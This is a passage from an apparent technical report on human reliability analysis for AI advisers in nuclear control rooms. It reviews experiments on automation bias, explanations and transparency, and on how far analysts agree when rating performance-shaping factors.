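The table compares these results. The last column covers only the answers that would not have been errors without the adviser, and gives the share of them that wrong advice turned into errors.

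| Experiment | Unaided error | Error with wrong advice | Ratio | Highest possible ratio | Share turned into errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues, skin images | 49% | 56% | 1.14 | 2.0 | 14% |
| Hedman and colleagues, eardrums | 59% | 75% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 39% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues, same mistake as the AI | 40% | 57% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 28% |
| Alberdi and colleagues, missed cancers | 54% | 79% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 54% |
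| Bernstein and colleagues, false alarms | 51% | 86% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 71% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, missed cancers | 2.7% | 33% | 12 | 37 | 31% |

### Why the ratios do not transfer to a control room

The ratios for wrong advice, which run from 1.1 to 1.7 with one exception, can't be applied directly as multipliers to control-room tasks, because the largest possible ratio depends on the baseline error rate. If people fail 20% of the time on their own, wrong advice can at most multiply their errors by five, since an error rate can't exceed 100%. Control-room tasks start with error rates near 0.01 or 0.001, so their errors could rise by a factor of up to a hundred or a thousand.

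In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, the ceiling limits the ratio for false alarms. The ratio is seven times as high for missed cancers, even though wrong advice turned only 31% of right answers into errors there, compared with 71% for false alarms. Radiologists already gave false alarms half the time without the wrong advice, so that error rate could at most roughly double.

Suppose an analyst wants to apply the eardrum result to a diagnosis with a nominal error probability of 0.01. The answer depends on what the analyst assumes will stay the same:

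- The ratio (1.27): 0.01 × 1.27 = 0.013
- The ratio of the odds (2.1), as in the corrected SPAR-H rule: 0.021
- The share turned into errors (39%): 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.39 = 0.40

The highest answer is about 30 times the lowest. Keeping the ratio assumes that wrong advice makes people's existing weaknesses somewhat worse. Keeping the share assumes that some people accept the advice however good their own diagnosis would have been. The second assumption seems closer to how automation bias works. But a crew that fails only once in 100 attempts probably has clear evidence, which should also help it reject wrong advice, so 0.40 is probably too high for an easy diagnosis.

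The missed cancers come closest to a test, because the radiologists almost never missed them unaided. Wrong advice still turned nearly a third of the right answers into errors. The data come from five people reading four images, and the 95% confidence interval for the unaided miss rate is 0.4% to 16%. If that rate were 16%, the ratio would be about 2 instead of 12.

The shares also allow a rough check on the existing methods. An analyst who knows that the advice is wrong can treat it as misleading information, which gives an error probability of 0.5 in SPAR-H and a base probability of 0.3 in IDHEAS-ECA. Both fall within the table's range of 14% to 71%. This is decent evidence that existing factors suffice, at least for the average size of the effect. But the range is wide, and a single level for "misleading" doesn't distinguish the dermatologists from the radiologists, who were more easily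 swayed.

Other differences between these experiments and a control room could make a crew check advice either more or less than the doctors did. The doctors worked alone and no patient could come to harm, whereas a crew has procedures, colleagues and a strong reason to be careful. But the scripted advisers were wrong for 13% to 21% of the images, and a crew whose adviser is wrong once in 1,000 cases would have far less reason to keep checking.

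### How much experience and the other factors explain

Analysts would have little need for a trust factor if the existing factors predicted who follows wrong advice. Of those factors, experience is the most likely to do so, and in some experiments it is a strong predictor.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written breast-imaging cases with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Junior residents chose the correct management in 45% of cases when the estimate was wrong and 77% when it was right. Senior residents hardly changed, at 89% and 91%. The seniors' median confidence was 1 out of 5 in the wrong estimates and 5 in the right ones, while the juniors' was 3 in the wrong ones. The seniors' trust was better calibrated, and an analyst could have predicted that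 from their training.

Training level was the only significant predictor of following wrong advice in this experiment. However, the statistical model included only one other predictor, the type of case, so it couldn't have shown whether adding trust would improve the prediction. The experiment also had no unaided condition.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. When the false marks were hidden, all three experience groups rated 60% to 63% of the affected scans as unremarkable. When the marks were shown, the figure fell to 23% for inexperienced readers and 47% for moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63% for the most experienced.

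If any other rating counts as an error, inexperience made no difference to the unaided error rate but doubled the error rate when the AI was wrong. SPAR-H multiplies the probability of a diagnosis error by 10 for low experience, whether or not there is an adviser. The existing factor would therefore apply to the right people here but give the wrong error probability, because inexperience increased errors only when the advice was wrong. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had 30 readings.

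Experience doesn't always protect people from wrong AI advice. In *AISIM*, a radiology experiment, the odds of a participant's diagnosis matching wrong AI suggestions were 3.8 times as high when the participant could see them, and experience made no significant difference. In Hedman and colleagues' study, the effect of experience depends on the measure. On the three images with wrong advice, the error rate rose from 65% to 83% among students and from 44% to 64% among physicians with at least 11 years of experience. The relative increase was larger for the experienced physicians (a ratio of 1.45 against 1.28) because their error rate started lower. But wrong advice turned 51% of the students' right answers into errors, compared with 36% of the experienced physicians', which fits the paper's conclusion that less experienced doctors were more often misled.

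Training people to use AI may not be enough to keep its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o for six written cases. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with the error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

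The second group's 76.1% covers three cases with right advice and three with wrong advice. If the group did as well as the first on the cases with right advice, its error rate on the other three must have been about 38%, roughly four times as high. A rating of "high" for training, which halves the SPAR-H estimate, would be too generous for these physicians. The course may still have helped, though, because the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no unaided group.

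The evidence on workload and time is weaker. In the consultations that Cusacovich and colleagues studied, the assistant seemed to help less when a doctor had just handled many cases, but this could be chance (P = 0.08), and the analysis didn't separate right from wrong suggestions. Hedman and colleagues allowed 30 seconds per image, and the trial in Pakistan allowed 75 minutes for six cases, but neither varied the time, so an analyst would need other evidence to estimate how time pressure affects whether people follow wrong advice.

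In the simulated consultations, the assistant raised accuracy by 44 percentage points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by about 8 points on the easiest quarter. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because the researchers defined hard cases as those that unaided doctors in the same experiment got wrong. A case that doctors got wrong by chance would be counted as hard and would then seem to improve with AI. Still, the result for easy cases is a warning for control rooms, where most tasks already have low error probabilities and leave an adviser little to improve.

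People's reliance on an adviser may also depend only weakly on its accuracy. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* describes a simulation fitted to data on human reliance. When the adviser's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, the predicted share of advice that nurses accept rises by only about 8 percentage points. Across all conditions, the predicted share ranges from 42% for experienced nurses on simple tasks to 94% for novices on complex ones. If the simulation is roughly right, the existing factors of experience and complexity account for most of the variation in reliance.

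The order of presentation is another influence that the standard lists don't clearly cover. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a set of face-matching experiments, found that performance dropped steeply when the AI's predictions were wrong. It also cites preliminary evidence that people over-rely less if they decide first and see the prediction afterwards. Küper and colleagues' dermatologists worked in this order for each image and had the smallest effect in the table, but they differed from the other groups in many other ways, so this is only suggestive. An analyst could rate the order under procedures if the plant requires the crew to record a diagnosis before opening the adviser's.

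### Stated trust and actual reliance

Küper and colleagues tested directly whether trust predicts reliance. After the task, the dermatologists filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the AI. Those who reported more trust moved further towards its advice, but trust explained only 5.8% of the variation between them. The paper reports that trust explained 24% of the variation in how often people accepted right advice and 21% in how often they resisted wrong advice, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The higher figures are probably unsquared correlation coefficients.

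Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less. Interest in technology, confidence with it and enjoyment of hard thinking made no significant difference. A statistical model that included all these influences didn't fit the data well, so the researchers analysed them separately. The result therefore doesn't show how much trust would add once an analyst had already rated experience.

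Other studies also find a gap between what people report and what they do. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured the result. In that study, reliance fell less than stated trust did.

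The bigger gap is the lack of studies on whether people's attitudes to AI affect their performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, identified 11 studies that measured those attitudes beforehand, but none tested for this effect. An analyst would need to know whether it exists before rating trust in advance.

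Calibration looks more promising than trust, but good calibration may be a result of diagnostic skill. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment with 20 physicians in Japan, half of whom went through a step meant to calibrate their trust. The physicians diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when their trust was well calibrated and 20.8% when it wasn't. Skill could explain this difference, because a physician who already knows the diagnosis can easily judge whether the AI is right. The calibration step didn't help, since the group that used it diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly and the other group 46%.

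In at least one study, reliance changed while training and the interface stayed the same. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in one session that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file and in another that it would be deleted. The readers, images and AI results were the same in both sessions. When the AI result was wrong, false alarms were more common if it would stay on file (86% against 80.5%). Missed cancers were also more common (33% against 27%), although that difference could be due to chance.

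This supports the idea that something beyond skill and displays affects reliance. The effect is small compared with that of the wrong advice itself, and a defender of the existing factors could count it under work processes. Overall, the case for a factor based on operators' stated trust in the adviser is weak. These experiments also don't show how much crews with the same training, workload and interface would differ in their response to wrong advice.

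### When people reject good advice

Poor calibration can also mean relying on the AI too little. When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer in 1,245 of 1,384 cases (90%). They gained almost nothing from the AI's advice, although the AI was right about four times in five.

A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* found something similar with a language model. Physicians who could use the model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with conventional resources scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

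Experience often protects people from wrong advice, but it can also lead them to reject good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians first diagnosed ear images alone and then saw the AI's diagnosis. When they disagreed with it, professors accepted the AI's answer in 66% of cases and senior residents in 84%. Rejecting it was usually a mistake. Clinicians who did so were right only 32% of the time, and professors only 42%. Across all 1,300 assessments, the doctors corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's advice and made 46 new ones.

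In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for disease in the oesophagus disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the AI supported it. In a branch model, an analyst would therefore need to rate experience separately for correct and incorrect advice.

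For a risk estimate, though, over-reliance is more serious than under-reliance. A crew that ignores right advice usually does about as well as it would have done alone. Dermatologists switched to a wrong answer in only six of the 2,853 instances where they and the AI were both right at first. An analyst who gives the adviser no credit for reducing error has therefore already allowed for most under-reliance, but not for wrong advice, which can push error far above the unaided level.

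This reasoning fails if the plant changes other things because it has an adviser. If it cuts staff or removes displays, a crew that ignores the adviser may do worse than the old crew did.

### Automation bias as an organisational problem

Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that automation bias is a reliability problem of people and organisations, not a failure of AI models. He writes about experts who review nuclear safety documents with AI help, not control-room operators. These reviewers may have months to finish a review, so time pressure is a smaller danger. He worries that after a long run of good AI output, they will check less, lose the skill to review without AI and assume a colleague has checked.

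Early tests of oversight would then go out of date, as they would if operators came to trust an adviser. Stein admits that direct evidence from nuclear regulation is limited, because this use of AI is new, and draws on other fields. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft after the system misclassified them, killing three people. A later analysis attributed the shootdowns to unwarranted trust in the system, which it traced to development, training and organisational culture. Stein also cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag, so a second operator may not catch what the first missed.

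He proposes five controls:

- Independent verification: for conclusions that matter to safety, a qualified reviewer forms a first view before seeing the AI's.
- Uncertainty and limits: the system shows its confidence, its assumptions and how close a case is to a threshold.
- Traceability: each finding links to the documents and requirements behind it.
- Manual practice: staff regularly do some reviews without AI.
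- Accountability and monitoring: a named person answers for each judgement, and the organisation tracks how often reviewers accept or dispute the AI's output and whether they catch planted errors.

The first control fits the preliminary evidence on deciding before seeing the AI's answer, though a crew with only minutes to find a leak may not have time for it. Manual practice and planted errors would transfer easily to simulator training. Accountability is trickier. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally responsible made fewer automation-bias errors, but the radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study deferred more to wrong AI results when those results would stay on record, perhaps because visibly disagreeing with the AI felt risky. Stein proposes having reviewers document their doubts to make disagreement legitimate.

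Some evidence also suggests that the problem may be smaller in practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. They found no detectable difference, which counts against wholesale copying of the chatbot's assessments. However, they did not plant wrong advice, so the result doesn't show how the doctors would have responded to it.

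Analysts who accept Stein's argument can account for it under work processes, which SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA both rate. But poor work processes only double the SPAR-H estimate for a diagnosis error, from 0.01 to 0.02, which is a much smaller increase than wrong advice caused in the experiments. The doubling would matter much more if the analyst applied it to the crew's response to wrong advice, where it could raise the error probability from 0.30 to 0.60. The results of Stein's planted-error tests could help an analyst choose the work-processes rating.

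## Evidence on explanations and transparency as influences on error

Analysts can use a performance-shaping factor only if they know whether a better rating raises or lowers the error probability. More training and more time, for example, should both reduce errors. If a better rating can do either, no single multiplier for the factor can be right.

Experiments have found mixed effects of explanations and transparency on error. Some ways of showing people more information reduce errors, while others make people more likely to accept whatever the adviser recommends. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh want transparency included in lists of performance-shaping factors partly because it shapes operators' confidence in the automation and their mental model of it.

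### Seeing into the automation and seeing through it

Bye uses "seeing through" automation to mean understanding its function and use. He credits Skraaning and Jamieson with the distinction between seeing into automation and seeing through it, but they define seeing through differently. According to *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), operators can see into automation if its goals, activities, inner workings and effects are visible to them. They see through it if it works so well that they feel they are dealing directly with the process, as when someone steering a remote robot forgets the equipment in between.

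The original definition of transparency is a problem for an opacity scale, because a system that operators see through, without noticing how it works, is almost completely opaque but can still be safe. Electronic stability control in cars, for example, corrects skids without notifying the driver. Skraaning and colleagues credit it with saving thousands of lives a year and see little reason to show drivers how it works.

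Boeing took the same approach on the 737 MAX with MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor reported too steep a climb. It left MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the pilots' transition training. When the sensor failed, the pilots had to counter a system they hadn't been told about. MCAS was no more hidden than stability control, but it depended on a sensor whose failure required the pilots to step in.

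An AI adviser can't disappear in this way, because the crew has to read its recommendation. Designers have to decide how much of the adviser to show. Bye counts giving reasons for its conclusions as seeing through the adviser, but in the original terms this would be a limited form of seeing into it. Skraaning and colleagues call this middle option "translucent", meaning that operators get a simplified rationale for a system they can't fully understand. In 2020 they knew of no design framework for it.

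### Control-room experiments with licensed crews

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The first two concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers, interlocks and protection systems. In the more transparent versions, the displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and the crews got dedicated displays and spoken messages about what the automation was doing.

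In the third experiment, an automated agent ran a cold start-up of the whole plant, and the crew had to monitor it and step in when it was interrupted. The transparent version added separate displays showing the current step, alerts, planned actions and a history of the agent's actions. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) gives the results for each measure.

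| Measure | Transparent component automation | Transparent start-up agent |
|---|---|---|
| Response to plant upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detecting deviations in the process | Better | Worse |
| Achieving the goals of the task | Better | No difference |
| Mental workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in one experiment, better in the other | No difference |

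Situation awareness improved only in the experiment where the spoken messages covered which equipment had failed and also why. Crews using the start-up agent also verified less system information when they had the extra displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews couldn't monitor the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

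Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers shouldn't assume the benefits of transparency extend to automation that acts like an agent. This seems right, although the experiments can't show exactly what went wrong, because the start-up agent differed from the component automation both in what it did and in where its information appeared.

Like the start-up agent, an adviser may cover the whole plant and will probably have its own screen, which could draw attention away from the instruments. But the agent carried out procedures, whereas an adviser leaves the action to the crew, so the experiments don't show whether transparency would help a crew reject a wrong diagnosis. They do show that giving real operators more information about automation can make them better or worse at noticing trouble in the plant.

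### Experiments with proposals

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, including the three-part nuclear study. In six of them, people had to respond to proposals from the automation, which is closer to the job of a crew with an adviser. Three found that transparency made people better at both accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones, and one found no such effect. Workload didn't increase in any of the six.

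In one experiment, airline pilots verified the proposed plans less when the system was more transparent. This result is harder to interpret. The pilots may have needed fewer checks because the display already showed them enough, or they may have trusted the system more.

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues is the best support for a transparency factor with a fixed direction, but its evidence is limited. Only four of the 17 studies used subject-matter experts, more than half were military, and the smallest had ten participants. The studies also reported their statistics too unevenly for a rigorous quantitative comparison, so the review is not a meta-analysis.

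Eight of the 17 studies used the same design model, which divides transparency into levels: what the automation is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed attempts to validate this model and found inconsistent results. Different teams had also displayed different information for nominally the same level. Rating an adviser as "level 2" would therefore not specify a single condition.

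A more recent study of decision aids for controlling uninhabited vehicles, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), also found that greater transparency helped people use the automation more accurately. Letting them choose the level of transparency brought no further improvement.

### What language-model explanations do

A language model can fluently explain any answer, including a wrong one, but the concern that explanations persuade people regardless of accuracy predates these models. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right.

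In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each. Participants answered each question after seeing a response from a fictitious language model, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the response included an explanation and whether it included links to sources.

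Palod and colleagues used harder problems and a smaller sample, with 25 people in each condition. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems, which were maths, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong. Some participants saw only the answers. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

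| Experiment | What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| | With explanation | 78% | 83% |
| | With sources | 73% | 68% |
| | With both | 80% | 77% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| | With argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| | With reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| | With summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
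| | With arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong, so even without an explanation their participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, as an analyst would want from a favourable condition.

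Arguments for and against had a similar effect in the other experiment, which is why Palod and colleagues recommend them. Their figures don't support their other conclusion, that reasoning traces make people accept answers regardless of correctness. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both. Each condition had about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of four to seven points could easily be due to chance, including the apparent advantage of arguing both sides.

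The effect may also depend on what the user already knows. Among people who said they knew the solution, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% of those who saw arguments for and against. Among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time, the figures were 47% for the answer alone and 64% for both sides. These figures are rough, because each condition had only about 200 judgements split across three levels of familiarity. They still suggest that the same explanation might help an experienced crew less than a new crew, or even make the experienced crew's judgements worse.

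Neither experiment involved experts. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, reviewed research on experts such as doctors and social workers and concluded that explanations have rarely worked well for them in practice. They often dismissed explanations as too technical or irrelevant to the task, and explanations sometimes led to over-reliance.

### When a persuasive explanation stops helping

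An explanation that makes people accept more advice, both right and wrong, can still reduce errors overall if enough of the advice is right. Suppose, in an invented example, that an explanation raises acceptance of right advice from 80% to 90% and acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 60%. People then accept 10 more of every 100 pieces of right advice and 20 more of every 100 pieces of wrong advice.

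If rejecting right advice is as bad as accepting wrong advice, the explanation breaks even when the adviser's accuracy, p, satisfies:

0.10 × p = 0.20 × (1 − p)

This gives p = 2/3, so the explanation helps if the adviser is right more than two-thirds of the time and does harm below that.

A control-room crew, by contrast, can reject correct advice and still work out the fault. Suppose crews that reject the advice diagnose the fault correctly 95% of the time, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice is right, the explanation lowers their error probability only from 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010 to 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. When it is wrong, the explanation raises the error probability from 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.43 to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.62. The explanation now reduces overall error only if the adviser is right more than 97% of the time.

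| Adviser's accuracy | Wrong judgement of the advice, without explanation | With explanation | Wrong diagnosis by a skilled crew, without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 67% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

At 90% accuracy, the explanation makes people better at judging the advice but makes the skilled crew worse at diagnosing the fault. The better a crew diagnoses faults without the adviser, the less it gains from accepting more correct advice and the more it loses from accepting wrong advice.

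The 97% break-even accuracy is probably too high, because a crew that rejects correct advice has often already misread the plant. If such crews diagnosed the fault correctly only half the time, the break-even accuracy would fall to about 79%. Even 79% would be demanding in rare events, where the adviser may be right much less often.

By the same arithmetic, the explanations Kim and colleagues tested look better than their warning about over-reliance suggests. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by less than five, so they help if the AI is right more than about 29% of the time. Participants' own answers were slightly more accurate with explanations (47.7%) than without (44.5%). But if people who rejected an answer could find the right one 95% of the time, the same changes in acceptance would help only if the AI were right more than about 89% of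 the time.

An explanation of this kind could lower the error probability for a familiar fault and raise it for a rare one, even with the same crew and the same screen.

### Cheap checks and signs of competence

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple theory of why the results vary so much. It argues that an explanation is useful only so far as it lets the user verify that the advice is correct. It matters much less whether the explanation is easy to understand or describes the AI's actual reasoning. The paper also suggests that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes verification easy, which would account for the many disappointing experiments.

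Checking an adviser's recommendation saves effort only if it takes less work than doing the task again. For example, an adviser might recommend isolating generator B because radiation has risen on B's steam line and not on A's. The crew can confirm or reject this in seconds by looking at two readings. If the adviser instead cites a resemblance to past ruptures, the explanation saves no effort, because the crew can check it only by diagnosing the fault themselves.

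People who can't or don't check advice have to judge it in some other way, and a fluent explanation looks like a sign of competence. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment rated how well each response justified its answer, and explained answers without sources scored 5.5 out of 7 whether they were right or wrong. Some participants also wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking an explanation, which is a mistake when the answer is right.

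Palod and colleagues asked people whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 57% of the reasoning traces. A different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they couldn't reveal how the AI had reached its answer. People also accepted more wrong answers with these arguments than with any other type of explanation.

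Visible flaws in an explanation can help people reject a wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, followed by figures that make it about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. There were only three such questions, so something else about them may explain part of the gap. Still, an analyst who rated the explanations by coherence would have given better scores to the ones whose wrong answers people accepted more often.

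When people open them, sources have the opposite effect to fluency, because they let people check the answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't open the sources they had. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway. They also spent about twice as long on the question, and a crew in an emergency may not have that time.

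Poor sources could do harm. Kim and colleagues' links were real and mostly accurate, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave the answer little support. A good display of evidence may change what people think of an adviser without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches each claim in a language model's answer to evidence in scholarly papers. The 26 people who tested it trusted the model less with it than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on the model didn't change significantly. This may be partly because several had little time to edit the answers.

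### Rating how easily a crew can verify the advice

Rating explanation quality on a single scale from poor to good is not defensible if "good" means clear, complete, coherent or satisfying to the user, because all of these can make wrong advice more convincing. The earlier draft levels partly avoid this problem, since their best level requires reasons that the crew can check and that would differ if the advice were wrong. It would be simpler to drop the word "quality" and rate directly whether the reasons meet those two conditions.

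The case for including interface opacity as a factor is stronger. Transparency usually helped people who were responding to proposals, and it helped licensed crews with component automation. But the scale should not be based on how much the adviser discloses, because the extra displays for the start-up agent made crews worse at detecting deviations. It should measure whether the crew can see what they need to judge a particular recommendation, preferably on displays they already use. That is close to verifiability, so one factor could replace both, which would remove one way of counting the same problem twice.

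Its levels might look like this:

| Level | What the crew can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Confirm or reject the advice from independent readings much faster than they could diagnose the fault | The adviser names the radiation readings for both steam lines, and the crew can see them on the main panel |
| Costly to verify | Check the advice, but only by doing most of the diagnosis themselves | The adviser gives a recommendation and a general reason |
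| Impossible to verify in time | Find no available evidence that would show the advice to be wrong | The adviser and the crew's displays depend on the same failed sensor |

The comparison with a fresh diagnosis keeps the scale's first two levels mostly separate from the existing factor for available time. The scale also differs from the transparency factor in IDHEAS-ECA, which is mainly about whether staff can predict what the system will do. A crew might be unable to predict an adviser's next recommendation but still be able to check each one quickly.

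Making an explanation easier to verify should reduce error more consistently than making it more persuasive, because an easy, sound check helps a crew accept right advice as well as reject wrong advice. The results for sources and most of those for transparent proposals fit this. The support is indirect, however, because none of these experiments varied how much effort checking took while keeping the rest of the explanation the same. An analyst would also have to confirm that the check doesn't rely on the same sensors as the adviser.

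A crew may not check the advice even when checking is easy. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study did not open the links, although opening one took a single click. Verifiability describes the checks that the adviser and the displays make possible, so an analyst would still need evidence from exercises about how often crews carry them out.

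## Whether analysts could rate and quantify a new factor

A factor that describes a real influence on error can still be of little use to analysts. They have to rate it before an accident, from something they can observe, and different analysts should reach the same rating. Someone also has to measure how much each rating changes the error probability. The established factors fall short on this measurement and do little better on agreement between analysts.

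### What an analyst could observe beforehand

| Factor | What the analyst could look at | Likely agreement between analysts | Data for a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust calibration | Records of how crews handled wrong advice planted in exercises | Good with records, poor if analysts guess from training or attitudes | The same exercises, which measure the error probability itself |
| Explanation quality | Explanations the adviser gives for simulated faults, including when it is wrong | Poor for "clear" or "helpful", better for whether they name independent readings | Mostly experiments outside control rooms |
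| Interface opacity | The display and the design documents | Fairly good, if the levels list what the crew can see | IDHEAS-ECA weights from other kinds of system |

Interface opacity is the easiest of the three to rate. An analyst can look at the screen and note whether it shows the readings the adviser used and whether it flags unfamiliar cases. Verifiability, the suggested replacement for both opacity and explanation quality, takes more work to rate, but analysts could measure it by timing a few operators as they check a recommendation and as they diagnose the same fault from scratch.

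Analysts should agree on trust calibration once a plant has exercise records, because they only have to count. But if crews followed wrong advice in 12 of 40 exercises, an analyst can put 0.30 directly on the wrong-advice branch of the event model, and turning that figure into a rating of "unfavourable" and then into a multiplier would only lose information. A rating would be useful mainly for a plant or a type of fault with no exercises of its own, where the analyst has the least evidence for choosing one.

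### How far analysts disagree about existing factors

Liao, Morrow and colleagues (2016), in *Testing the Internal At-Power Application of the IDHEAS HRA Method*, tested a method related to IDHEAS-ECA. The NRC had developed this method with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US utilities' research organisation, partly to reduce disagreement between analysts. Two teams from industry and two from the NRC took a two-day course, received the same information and could interview the same operator. The project team served as a fifth team. Even under these good conditions for agreement, the five estimates differed widely.

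| What the crew had to do | Highest estimate compared with lowest |
|---|---|
| Isolate a ruptured steam generator | About 100 times |
| Start "bleed and feed" cooling despite a misleading flow reading | About 10 times |
| Reopen a cooling valve after a fire | About 10 times |
| Stop the reactor coolant pumps | About 10 times |
| Reduce reactor pressure after a small leak | About 1,000 times |

All the teams agreed that the ruptured steam generator was the easiest task, yet their estimates for it had the second-widest spread. The misleading flow reading was the test's closest match to a wrong AI recommendation, because it showed water going to the steam generators when none was arriving. In that task, the teams agreed on the main way the crew might fail but chose neighbouring branches of the same decision tree, and that difference alone changed the estimate about tenfold.

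The teams' estimates for stopping the pumps were fairly close, even though the teams had different ideas of how the crew would fail. The teams also gave their own expected error probabilities before they saw the calculated ones, and these differed by more than a factor of ten for three of the five tasks. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably about how crews behave, which sharper definitions of the factors wouldn't resolve.

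The results are preliminary and come from only five teams, but the problem affects more than one method. In the US benchmark study, several teams applied each method, which let the NRC separate differences between analysts from differences between methods.

A worked example by NRC staff shows that one judgement can change an error probability fivefold in IDHEAS-ECA. In *Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application*, Hunter, Pan and colleagues analysed a crew that has to start bleed and feed cooling after the plant loses outside power. They assumed that the crew wouldn't hesitate, since there was little hope of restoring the normal water supply. They therefore left out failures of decision-making and got a probability of 0.004 for a cognitive error. An analyst who thinks the crew might hesitate would get 0.02.

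The chance of running out of time was just as sensitive. Hunter and colleagues took 5 minutes as the typical response and 20 minutes as the time available. The chance of being too late is 0.0005 if the slowest 5% of crews need at least twice the typical time, and 0.02 if they need at least three times as long. Choosing the higher value for both judgements gives a total of about 0.04, nine times the total from the lower values.

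They also had to count how many signals were competing for the crew's attention. A few competing signals raise the probability of a detection failure from 0.0001 to 0.003, and Hunter and colleagues say the guidance on counting needs to be more specific. An AI adviser would make the counting harder, because one analyst might treat its message as an extra signal and another as a summary that replaces several.

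### What guidance has achieved

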